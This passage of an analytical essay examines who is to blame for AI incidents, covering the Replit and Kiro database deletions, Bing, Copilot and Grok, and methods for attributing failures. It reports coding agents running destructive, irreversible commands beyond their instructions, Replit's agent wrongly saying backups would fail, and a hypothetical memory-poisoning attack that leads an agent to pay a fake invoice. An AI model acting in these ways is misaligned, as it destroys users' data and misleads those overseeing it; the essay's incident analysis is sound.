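Cases like these show little about how often design is to blame. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this frequency in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They collected 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database and used a language model to identify, from news reports, the 286 incidents that happened at work. For 214 of these, they could match what the AI was doing to a listed job task, such as researching case law. Some incidents involved several tasks, so there were 482 task occurrences in all.

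They described the AI systems by twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative or practical, and fast or explainable. They also surveyed 202 workers and 197 AI developers about which traits an AI should have for each task. They then used the language model to judge from the news which traits each system had shown, and whether the incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite trait. An incident counted as "misaligned AI" when a trait that workers did not want was a but-for cause. By this measure, 179 of the 214 incidents, or about 84%, involved misalignment, across 378 task occurrences.

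De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues assign fault by comparing the two surveys. If workers wanted a practical system, developers wanted an imaginative one, and the system's imaginativeness led to the incident, the developers may be responsible. If both groups wanted a practical system but it was imaginative anyway, the researchers attribute the incident to another cause. They place 293 task occurrences in the first category and 85 in the second. They give the developers' share as 73.6%, although 293 out of 378 is 77.5%.

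The study describes the first group as cases where developers had "deliberately designed" the unwanted trait, but it did not have the design records. The 197 developers it surveyed were engineers in the United States, and nothing connects them to the particular systems that failed. When a legal research tool invents court cases, the language model may classify the tool as "imaginative". If the surveyed developers liked imagination in legal research, the invented cases then look like a deliberate choice, although the tool's makers much more likely wanted real cases and failed to get them.

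The rule can miss bad design for the same reason. The engineers and users of Google's app surely all wanted it to tell people from gorillas, so a rule based on preferences would not hold Google responsible for the label. But developers who want the right result can still be negligent if they test too little to get it, and this kind of negligence is common.

Human readers mostly agreed with the language model's judgments about traits, but they relied on the same news reports, and reporters often do not know why a system failed. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot establish causation as a controlled experiment would. Their percentages are better read as showing how often workers and developers want different things from AI in the kinds of work where incidents get reported.

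One of their examples does contain evidence about priorities. Amazon used software to dismiss delivery drivers in its Flex programme, largely for lateness, with little human review. An engineer said people inside the company considered the programme a great success whose benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage". One engineer's remark does not prove what the company intended, but it is better evidence of Amazon's choices than a survey of other developers could be.

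### The hindsight objection

Developers have a good answer to much of this, which is that a missing safeguard looks obvious after an attack because everybody now knows where to look. Before the release, the attack was one of thousands of possible failures, most of which never happened. In a 1995 experiment, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave people evidence about whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Among those who learned that the flood had happened, a majority thought the city was negligent for not taking it.

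Jurors and journalists always judge AI incidents knowing the outcome. A quick repair can bias them further, because it makes the incident look easy to prevent. American federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Google dropped a label within days of Alciné's tweet, which shows that dropping it was easy but does not show that somebody should have thought of it in May.

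The usual reply is to ask what the developer knew before the release, or could have found out with little effort. There is some evidence about this for Google Photos. Zunger said after the incident that Google had had problems with people of all races "being labelled as dogs", according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). He did not say when those problems appeared. If they appeared before the launch, Google already knew that its software mistook people for animals, and it could easily have foreseen which version of that mistake would be the worst.

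Flickr, another photo service, launched automatic tags at about the same time, and they labelled a picture of a Black man "ape", The Guardian reports. That two services had the problem suggests the error was common enough for a modest test to find, though Google's defenders could say it cannot have been obvious if two capable teams missed it. The company whose mistake came to light second also had at least a short warning.

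A former employee told The New York Times that Google's Nest home-security camera later mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that Google fixed the fault before customers had the feature. By then Google knew what to look for, so the episode does not prove that it should have known in 2015, but it does show that ordinary testing can catch this kind of error. Together with the former employees' statement that too few people tried the Photos feature, it makes it a fairly weak excuse to say that the "gorillas" label was foreseeable only in hindsight.

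The reply is much weaker when the attack is new and skilful, because knowing that attackers will come does not tell an engineer what to build. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. At that level, nearly every AI failure is foreseeable, so a critic who relies on foreseeability alone would make the developer liable for nearly all of them. The critic also needs to identify a design that engineers could have built at the time and that would have stopped the attack without ruining the product. Bryson implies that one existed for Tay when she says that "the established state of the art was of a higher standard", but her post does not name a bot that met that standard.

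Records from before the release are the best protection against hindsight. If a Microsoft tester had listed "repeat after me" as a risk in February 2016, nobody could say that critics had spotted the risk only afterwards. A long and careful list that left it out would be a good defence for the company. Developers seldom publish such lists in full. Courts can order a company to hand them over, and under the European Union's new product liability rules, a court can presume a defect if the company refuses.

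## The case against looking for a single culprit

People who blame users and people who blame the design both ask whose fault a failure was. Accident investigators usually put that question off because, in their experience, serious harm tends to come from several weak safeguards failing at once. Investigators who look for a culprit tend to stop when they find one, leaving the other weaknesses in place.

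An early example comes from the Second World War, when American bomber pilots kept moving the wrong lever just after landing, which retracted their wheels. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist working for the Army Air Forces, noticed that the levers for the wheels and the wing flaps looked alike and sat close together. Fitting them with differently shaped knobs largely ended the mistakes.

Aviation investigators later developed formal schemes for finding causes beyond the operator's error. Ezell and colleagues describe one that sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it more likely, poor supervision, and the organisation's practices. Investigators start with the pilot's error and then examine the other levels.

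Under the international rules on air accidents, the purpose of an investigation is also to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. One reason is that a mechanic who expects lawyers to use his answers against him will say less. Another is that a court asks whether somebody broke a duty, while an investigator may want to fix a weakness that nobody had a duty to fix. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's findings of probable cause out of damages suits, but lawyers can still use the facts its investigators collected, and passengers' families can still sue.

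### Three kinds of factor

Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents. They use the term "system factors" for flaws in how people trained or built the agent, which stay the same wherever it runs. These flaws can be in the training data, the system prompt or the scaffolding, the ordinary software that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

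Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. A customer-service agent might normally check a shopper's order history, but give generic advice whenever the order system limits the agent's requests.

The remaining group consists of errors by the model. Ezell and colleagues call these cognitive errors, without assuming that the model has a humanlike mind. The model may overlook or misunderstand something, make a bad choice, or carry out a good one badly. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website might miss existing code and plan to duplicate it.

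People notice model errors first because they are closest to the harm, but in this framework those errors arise from the other two groups, so "the model made a mistake" is rarely a complete explanation. Some flaws fit more than one group. A badly specified training reward, for example, is part of the system but also reflects how somebody defined the task. Ezell and colleagues would put it in whichever group helps someone find a fix. That approach is sensible for prevention, but it makes the framework a poor way to count how often each party is at fault.

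### Replit, where the company accepted fault

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database, though nobody had attacked the agent. The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He had spent more than 100 hours building an app with the agent by describing what he wanted. According to SaaStr's account of the incident, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

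The model contributed by running destructive commands during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin's instructions were clear, with eleven warnings in capital letters. But in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) says of a database incident that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities.

The agent's permissions let it alter live data because Replit used a single database for both testing and real customers. Lemkin had not realised this, and in his account he asks, "Our fault?" There was also no effective approval step. Replit had no mode in which the agent could plan without acting, and Lemkin's only way to impose a freeze was to tell the agent about it.

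Replit's agent told Lemkin that the backups would not work, but they did, and he recovered the data. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Despite the recovery, the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) records "permanent data loss".

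If the databases had been separate, the same commands would have destroyed only test data. An enforced freeze would have blocked the commands, and a model that obeyed its instructions would not have issued them. Each of these failures was therefore a but-for cause. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent said it had panicked and called what happened "a catastrophic failure on my part". A model's account of its reasons may be wrong, like any of its other output, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

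Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit began separating the databases that weekend, and its *Data recovery* page now gives a different recovery method for each database. Replit also gave the agent access to the missing documentation and began work on a planning mode, although Lemkin doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

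Masad's apology settled who would answer for the loss. An inquiry meant only to find a culprit could have stopped there, without explaining why the model ignored eleven warnings. The fixes he announced don't explain this either, because they concern the software around the model.

### Kiro, where the company blamed a user

Amazon responded very differently seven months later. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

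Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one spending-tracking service in one region, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon wrote an internal report but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so the public has only the anonymous sources' account and the company's replies.

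| Layer | What the sources or Amazon have said | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Why it preferred this to a smaller change |
| Permissions | Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, which Amazon called "broader permissions than expected" | How the engineer came to have them |
| Approvals | No second person had to approve the change; Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default | Whether an engineer approved the deletion or had turned the requests off |
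| Backups | The interruption lasted 13 hours | What slowed the recovery |
| Operator instructions | Engineers allowed Kiro to make changes | What exactly they asked it to do |

Amazon's explanation is probably right about the permissions, since a narrower role would have stopped the deletion. But Amazon also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", because the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. That shows only that outages like this can happen without AI. The but-for test concerns this particular outage, and as Gizmodo points out, a person could have made the same error but didn't. To show that the AI's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need evidence that an engineer with the same task and permissions would probably have deleted the environment too.

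"User error" is also an odd description when the user is the company's own engineer. Amazon built Kiro, deployed it, employed the engineer and controlled the access rules, so every layer in the table was Amazon's. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it saw more to fix than one engineer's settings.

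The employee spoke of outages in the plural because the Financial Times also reported an incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon's public statement calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial that the incident affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both could be true if the incident affected something internal, but outsiders cannot check this.

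The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) makes the opposite mistake to Amazon's. It describes "unauthorized changes" by Kiro and classifies the event as an AI malfunction, although even the Financial Times' sources said engineers had let the agent go ahead.

### Blaming the wrong layer

The layer that failed may not appear in the record from the day of the incident. Many agents save notes for later sessions. Suppose an attacker writes on a web page that a certain supplier's invoices need no approval, and a bookkeeping agent reads the page and saves this as a company rule. Three weeks later, an employee asks the agent to clear the week's invoices, and it pays a fake one.

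That day's transcript contains an ordinary request and a bad payment, but no sign of an attacker. An investigator who reads only that transcript will probably conclude that the model is careless. The company may then switch to another model, which would read the same note and pay the next fake invoice.

A better investigator would run the request many times with the memory intact and many times with only the suspicious note removed. If the bad payments stop without the note, the note was a but-for cause. The rest of the design may still be at fault. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store information from permission for it to influence later actions. The agent could have kept the note without treating it as authority to spend money.

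Chen and colleagues also warn that a memory can cause harm without anyone poisoning it. An agent might learn, correctly, that it can skip confirmation when it clears a test database, and later apply the same rule to a live one. An investigator who checks only the original lesson or only the final deletion can miss the point where the agent began applying the rule too broadly.

Jarmak's review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records on coding agents concludes that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. For example, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that in March 2026, after a series of outages on its retail website, Amazon traced one of them to an engineer who had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". One could blame bad documentation, a bad agent or an incautious engineer,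 and each explanation would be partly right.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon nevertheless said the cause was "unrelated to AI". That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's own account of the agent's advice. The rest of Amazon's statement, that its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have", was better because it identifies both a mistake and the missing barrier that should have contained it.

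Users can also blame the wrong layer, or blame only one. Nolan also describes Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was updating a website with Claude Code when it destroyed the live database. A setup mistake on his new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and removing the checks that should have prevented the deletion. He was surely a cause, but so was the agent, which went ahead with an irreversible deletion based on wrong information about the system.

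### Finding the decisive step

A complete log should make it easier to find the cause of a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together to answer questions. Three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step in each run. A step is decisive if correcting it and letting the later steps adjust would have made the run succeed. This is the but-for test again, with the added rule that the earliest qualifying step counts as the cause.

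When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases on average. It found the decisive step more often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would have found about 21% of the agents and 12% of the steps. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the decisive step fell almost to zero.

Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the correct agent in 72.3% of the same 184 runs and the correct step in 52.7%. Its system maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total came out at step 19. The system used the map to trace the error to step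 16. The mapping seems to matter more than using a newer model, because the three recent models that Deng and colleagues tried found the correct step in less than 18% of cases when they read the whole log at once.

Researchers have also built a larger test, Who&When Pro, with known causes of failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), it has 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and checking that the outcome changed. On a sample of 300, Deng and colleagues found the faulty step in 80.3% of cases but identified the kind of error in only 41%. An investigator with a complete log can now often locate a mistake without being able to classify it. Inserted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, since the rest of the run worked. On the runs in the original, smaller test, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*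 (2026) reports that every method it compared was still markedly worse at finding the faulty step than at finding the responsible agent.

There may not be a single right answer. The experts who labelled the original runs were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and talked until they agreed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 289 failed runs that three experts marked independently, with their disagreements kept. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as causing the failure, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

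Some of this disagreement must be simple error. But if one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code, they may see different mistakes in the same log. Even in this technical exercise, deciding what went wrong depends partly on a judgment about what the agents should have done.

The answer in these tests also has to be a step in the log, and every step is an agent's action, so the blame always falls on an agent. In Replit's case, a perfect score would probably mean picking the command that deleted the data. The shared database and the missing approval could not be the answer, because neither was a step.

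### Does "everyone contributed" let the strongest party escape?

Critics of AI companies have good reason to distrust explanations that spread blame across many causes, because if everyone contributed, nobody in particular has to take responsibility. A company can list the user's prompt, an old document and an engineer's settings, and present its own design as just one factor among many. It can always make the list longer, and it has some control over which factors outsiders hear about. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

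Listing several causes does not mean dividing the blame equally among them. For each cause, we can ask who could have changed it, how easily, and what they knew. Lemkin could have kept real data away from an experimental tool, but only Replit could separate the databases for every customer, and he did not know that they were shared. In Amazon's case, the company owned every layer. In both cases, the company bears more responsibility under the full list of causes than it would if we blamed only an agent that panicked or a user who made a mistake. People who look for a single culprit often blame the person closest to the incident.

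The approach also does not excuse anyone who deliberately causes harm. If a thief uses a stolen password to make an agent wipe a database, investigators should still ask why one password was enough, but few people would doubt that the thief is to blame.

The reply is weaker on who investigates. Aviation can set blame aside because its investigators don't work for the airline, can demand its records and publish what they find. After an AI incident, the company usually investigates itself, and independent investigators are still mostly a proposal. A company that adopts aviation's reluctance to blame without accepting this scrutiny gets the leniency without the safeguards that justify it. Until independent investigations are common, a reasonable check on a company's list of causes is whether it includes something the company could have changed. Masad's list did, and so did Amazon's, which included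 the company's own access controls, although Amazon classified them as "user error".

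## Would the failure have happened without an adversarial user?

Investigators can partly judge whether an attack caused a failure by comparing how often the system produces the harmful output in ordinary use with how often it does so when people are trying to make it misbehave. The comparison gives an estimate of how often the output would not have occurred without the attack.

### Two rates and a formula

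Call the ordinary rate p0 and the rate under adversarial prompting p1. Now take a conversation in which somebody attacked the system and the harmful output appeared. The probability that the attack was necessary, so that the same conversation without it would have ended harmlessly, is

(p1 − p0) / p1.

Suppose the probability of a harmful output is 0.0001 without an attack (p0) and 0.01 with one (p1). Of 10,000 attacked conversations, about 100 will produce the harmful output, and about one would have produced it without the attack. The attack was therefore necessary in about 99 of the 100 failures.

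This formula expresses the but-for test as a probability. If an attack more than doubles the failure rate, the probability is above 50%, which is the usual standard of proof in a civil case. But the formula works only under certain assumptions, which *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) sets out to make precise. Two of these assumptions matter here.

The first assumption is no confounding, meaning that attacked and ordinary conversations are alike in everything else that affects the failure rate. This is often false, because people who attack chatbots tend to pick dangerous subjects, on which the chatbot might fail more often even if they asked politely. If the ordinary failure rate on those subjects is 0.005, the probability that the attack was necessary drops from 99% to 50%. So p0 should come from ordinary conversations on the same subject. A developer that uses its failure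 rate across all conversations will overestimate the probability that the attack was necessary.

The second assumption is that attacks never prevent the harm. A clumsy attack might, for example by including a phrase that triggers a filter. This matters less because such cases make the formula's result too low, so 99% is a minimum if the other assumption holds.

Even a correct answer is an average over a group of conversations. *Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2024) discusses a similar problem with herbicides, where knowing that a chemical causes cancer in general is not enough to determine how likely it is to have caused one person's cancer. An investigator who knows more about a conversation, such as which trick the user tried, should calculate the rates for conversations like that one.

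### How both sides can be right

Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary conversations for every hostile one. A million ordinary conversations will produce about 100 harmful outputs, and the corresponding thousand hostile ones will produce about 10. Ordinary use therefore accounts for about 91% of the harmful outputs, even though the attack was necessary in 99% of the hostile conversations that produced harmful outputs.

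A developer defending itself over one attacked conversation will quote the 99% figure, and a critic concerned with total harm will quote the 91% figure, even if they agree on all the underlying numbers. Whether attackers or ordinary users cause more of the harm depends on how rare attackers are. With 100 ordinary conversations for each hostile one, the two groups would produce equal numbers of harmful outputs. In the original example, banning every attacker would prevent only about 9% of harmful outputs.

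Neither percentage shows whether the developer should have foreseen the failure. An attack can be necessary in 99% of cases and still be so simple that any tester would have tried it. A fault that mostly affects ordinary users can also be hard to find, since a tester who held 1,000 ordinary conversations with this system would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### Bing's long conversations

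In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of people access to a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. Some of them soon reported unsettling replies. The chatbot told a Digital Trends reporter, for instance, that it wanted to be human.

In *The new Bing & Edge* (2023), a post about the first week of testing, Microsoft wrote that the trouble came in chats of 15 or more questions, when Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its intended tone. Microsoft did not say that attackers were responsible. It gave two likely reasons: very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft said the second problem "requires a lot of prompting so most of you won't run into it".

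A user with a long list of innocent questions could run into the first problem. The second needs a user to set the tone, but an upset user could do that without meaning to attack. To apply the formula to Microsoft's explanation, one would compare short chats with long ones, then hostile long chats with friendly long ones.

Microsoft published neither comparison in its posts. In a follow-up post under the same title, it limited users to five turns per chat, where a turn is one question and one reply, and said that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. That figure doesn't measure how often long chats went wrong. Trouble could also start at fifteen questions, or about 30 messages counting replies, so the share of chats long enough to cause it was at least 1% and may have been much higher.

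These early testers may not have been typical users either. In September 2023, when the limit was 30 turns, Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin wrote that "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously", according to Search Engine Roundtable. A chat of 50 messages has about 25 turns, so unusually long chats seem to have been more common in February, when many people were trying out something new and some were surely trying to break it.

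The five-turn limit was a sensible repair in either case, because it kept both hostile and friendly users from reaching the chat length at which Microsoft had seen problems. In an April account of its approach to the new Bing, Microsoft (2023) also wrote that it had used "state-of-the-art methods" to identify and measure potential harms and misuse before release. If those tests included long chats, their results would be the best evidence of whether Microsoft should have expected the problems.

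### Copilot and one man's transcript

A year later Microsoft did blame attackers. In February 2024 users posted disturbing replies from Copilot, the successor to the Bing chatbot. Microsoft said the behaviour was limited to a few prompts that people had "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", and was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended" (Fortune, 2024). With the second statement, Microsoft was in effect claiming that p0 is practically zero.

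Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, disputed this. He had asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". According to Fortune, Copilot first told him that he had a lot to live for, then suggested that perhaps he did not, and finished with a devil emoji. In Gizmodo's transcript, Copilot then wrote that Fraser could not tell whether it cared about him. Fraser said there was nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about how he got the replies.

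Judging from the published exchange, Fraser seems to have the stronger argument. A suicidal person might well ask that question in those words, so unless something earlier in the conversation had steered Copilot, his exchange counts as ordinary use whatever his motive was. But a single transcript can only show that p0 is above zero. It is equally compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand conversations about suicide and one in ten million.

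Microsoft's explanation fits some of the other replies better. Digital Trends described a prompt that users were trying and posting about on Reddit. In one reply to it, Copilot called itself "the most evil AI in the world", and in another it professed its love for a user. People who copied the prompt because of what it had done for others were at least hoping for a bad reply. Copilot also told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't "care if you live or die", according to The Star's *Microsoft probes reports bot issued bizarre, harmful responses* (2024). Microsoft gave the same explanation for all these replies, but it may be true of only some of them.

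Both versions appear in the OECD's incident monitor, in AI-generated summaries dated two days apart. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024) attributes the replies to prompts that bypassed the safety filters. According to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024), users got harmful replies "even with standard interactions". A researcher counting attacks from such a database could get a different total depending on which entry they read.

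### Why screenshots cannot supply the rates

People post a chatbot's strangest replies and ignore thousands of dull ones. Screenshots therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate, which requires the number of conversations in which a failure could have occurred. For a private chatbot, usually only the developer knows that number.

Screenshots can also mislead people about who causes the failures. Take the earlier example, with 100 harmful outputs from ordinary use and 10 from attacks. Suppose attackers post half of theirs, because they wanted screenshots, while ordinary users post one in a hundred. The public then sees five screenshots from attackers and one from an ordinary user. Anybody who studied those six would conclude that attackers cause most of the failures, when they cause about 9%. A developer that investigated only the cases in the news could make this mistake in good faith.

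Screenshots can also undercount deliberate attacks. They will miss many cases where someone uses a chatbot to break the law, because that person has a good reason to keep the result private.

### Grok's image edits

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where anyone can tag Grok under a post and get a public reply. In December 2025, xAI let users edit images this way. People began tagging Grok under photographs of women and children and asking it to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok often did. Because these exchanges were public, outsiders had a rare chance to count them.

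Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's safety account repeated the warning and said it removed illegal material and permanently suspended accounts (Fortune, 2026).

Grok seldom generated images of people undressed unless a user asked, so applying the formula mechanically would blame users for nearly all of these images. That answer is true but unhelpful, because Grok's compliance was just as necessary as the request. It is more useful to compare plain requests with requests disguised to get past a safeguard. If plain requests worked about as well, the disguise was unnecessary, and calling the request an "attack" describes the user's intentions but does not explain why the safeguards failed.

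AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, states that users "did not need to circumvent the system", because simple prompts were enough. The group classes the episode as foreseeable misuse, and its examples support this, since many are blunt one-line instructions. An audit of 43 incidents, cited in a later study from Delft University of Technology, also found users choosing substitute words to get around the safeguards. Neither source gives success rates for the two kinds of request.

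Researchers could estimate the volume of images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics' first report on the episode, used an AI model to classify 20,000 of Grok's images. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in The New York Times, did the same with 525,000 images and used an analytics company's count of Grok's posts to estimate a total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images, and its counts appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The later Delft study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), examined the requests as well as the images.

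The margins below are 95% sampling margins. They follow from the published counts and assume that each sample was random.

| Study | Sample | Estimate | Sampling margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire | ±0.7 points |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million images over nine days | ±0.1 points |
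| CCDH, all sexualised images | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | 65%, or about 3.0 million of 4.6 million | ±0.7 points, or about 31,000 images |
| CCDH, sexualised images of children | The same 20,000 | 101 images, or about 23,300 in total | About 19,000 to 28,000 |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image, 19 February to 27 March | 2.94% to 3.05% sexualised a real person at a user's explicit request | ±0.15 points |

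These small margins leave out most of the uncertainty. If CCDH's software wrongly labelled just 3% more images as sexualised than it missed, its total would be too high by nearly 140,000, more than four times the sampling margin. Bouchaud checked the main percentages by hand on 100 images, which could confirm them only to within about ten percentage points. The lower figure in the Delft range of 2.94% to 3.05% leaves out 57 conversations in which users said the picture was of themselves, so the range is not a margin of error.

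The definitions differ even more. Conger and colleagues counted images of women, whereas CCDH included men and children and treated underwear and swimwear as sexual. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or determine who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH's total works out at about 190 images a minute. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, according to Indicator. The two rates cover different dates and images, so they do not contradict each other, but seen separately they give very different impressions of the problem.

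Denominators can also change as people retell a finding. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok for any reason and found that at least a quarter asked for images. AI Forensics' policy brief later described all 50,000 as requests for images. CIR's *Grok'd* analysed 1,625 requests for abusive images, 72% of which concerned images of women. Because that sample included only abusive requests, it can show what the abuse was like but not how common it was.

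### What changed when X changed the design

The same formula can test the design by comparing the rate of harm under the released design with the rate under a safer one, rather than comparing attacked and ordinary conversations. Grok allows a rough version of this test because X began restricting the feature within days.

On 8 or 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. AI Forensics found that by 13 and 14 January the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. Taken at face value, this means that about 80% of such images would not have been made without the earlier design.

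That figure does not isolate the effect of the design, because the users changed at the same time. Verified users made 22% of the images before the restriction and nearly all of them afterwards. The outcry may also have deterred some people. And the 10% is a share of the images Grok produced, so it excludes requests that Grok refused. Still, such a large fall within two weeks makes it hard to believe that the same users would have produced as much abuse whichever image tool they had.

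In mid-January X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. All of the Delft data comes from after that announcement, so Fontana and colleagues could not measure any improvement. They had an AI model flag 2,643 suspicious conversations, and one person confirmed 1,526 of them. The abuse appeared throughout the five weeks and exceeded 6% of the image conversations on one day. Their 3% is not comparable with the earlier estimates of around half.

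The data can be used to test Musk's approach of punishing users. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Of these users, 170 were repeat offenders, who made 857 of the requests, and the nine most active made 309. If X had suspended every user immediately after a first offence, it would have prevented at most 687 cases, or 45%. That is substantial, but the other 55% were first offences, which only a change to Grok could have stopped.

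xAI has also sued one user, a man who faces criminal charges in South Carolina. It alleges that he "designed misleading prompts" to make sexual images of children, and it calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) reports. If the allegation is true, his deception may well have been necessary for the images he made. That would be an example of the 99% in the formula, and it would explain very little about the millions of images that other people got from Grok in January.

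The evidence on foreseeability is better than the evidence on rates. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images rose from about 312,000 in nine days to 4.4 million in the next nine, after Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The company's owner was therefore advertising a version of the use that caused the trouble, though with a picture of himself. European law also requires X to publish yearly assessments of the risks its service creates. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a low risk. Because X already knew that determined abusers were active in this area, it can't easily claim that they took it by surprise.

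### The figures that would settle it

For each of these systems, the developer could draw a random sample of conversations from the relevant weeks and have independent reviewers sort them into ordinary and hostile groups. The reviewers should classify each request before they see the reply, because they will tend to judge a request as hostile if they know the reply was bad. They would then count the harmful replies in each group.

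For Bing, the sample would need to separate short chats from long ones. For Copilot, it should contain only conversations about suicide and self-harm, and would have to be large. If 30,000 ordinary conversations of this kind contained no harmful reply, one could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 10,000. For Grok, the missing figures are how many people asked for sexualised edits of real people, how many of the requests were in plain words, and how often Grok refused each kind before and after every change that X made. The public images don't show how often Grok refused.

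Even a random sample of conversations would be confounded, because hostile users choose different subjects from other users. The developer could reduce this confounding by taking a set of attacked conversations, removing only the attack, and running both versions many times on the model in use at the time.

X has made this difficult for outsiders. It refused the Delft team's request for data in late 2025, and the researchers then collected public conversations through ten accounts that probably broke X's rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research into sexualised images on the platform by AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit.

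Courts and regulators have more power. In The New York Times' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of ChatGPT logs. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is investigating X and can fine companies that do not answer its questions accurately and completely. The European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok, but only until the end of 2026, and the Commission's investigation was still open in early December of that year.

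## What a chatbot's outputs can show by themselves

Outsiders who cannot get the developer's records still have the chatbot's replies and can usually ask it more questions. With this black-box access, they can rerun a conversation, try to work out the hidden instructions, and test whether the model has changed. They first need to know whether the chatbot actually produced the original reply.

### Checking a screenshot or transcript

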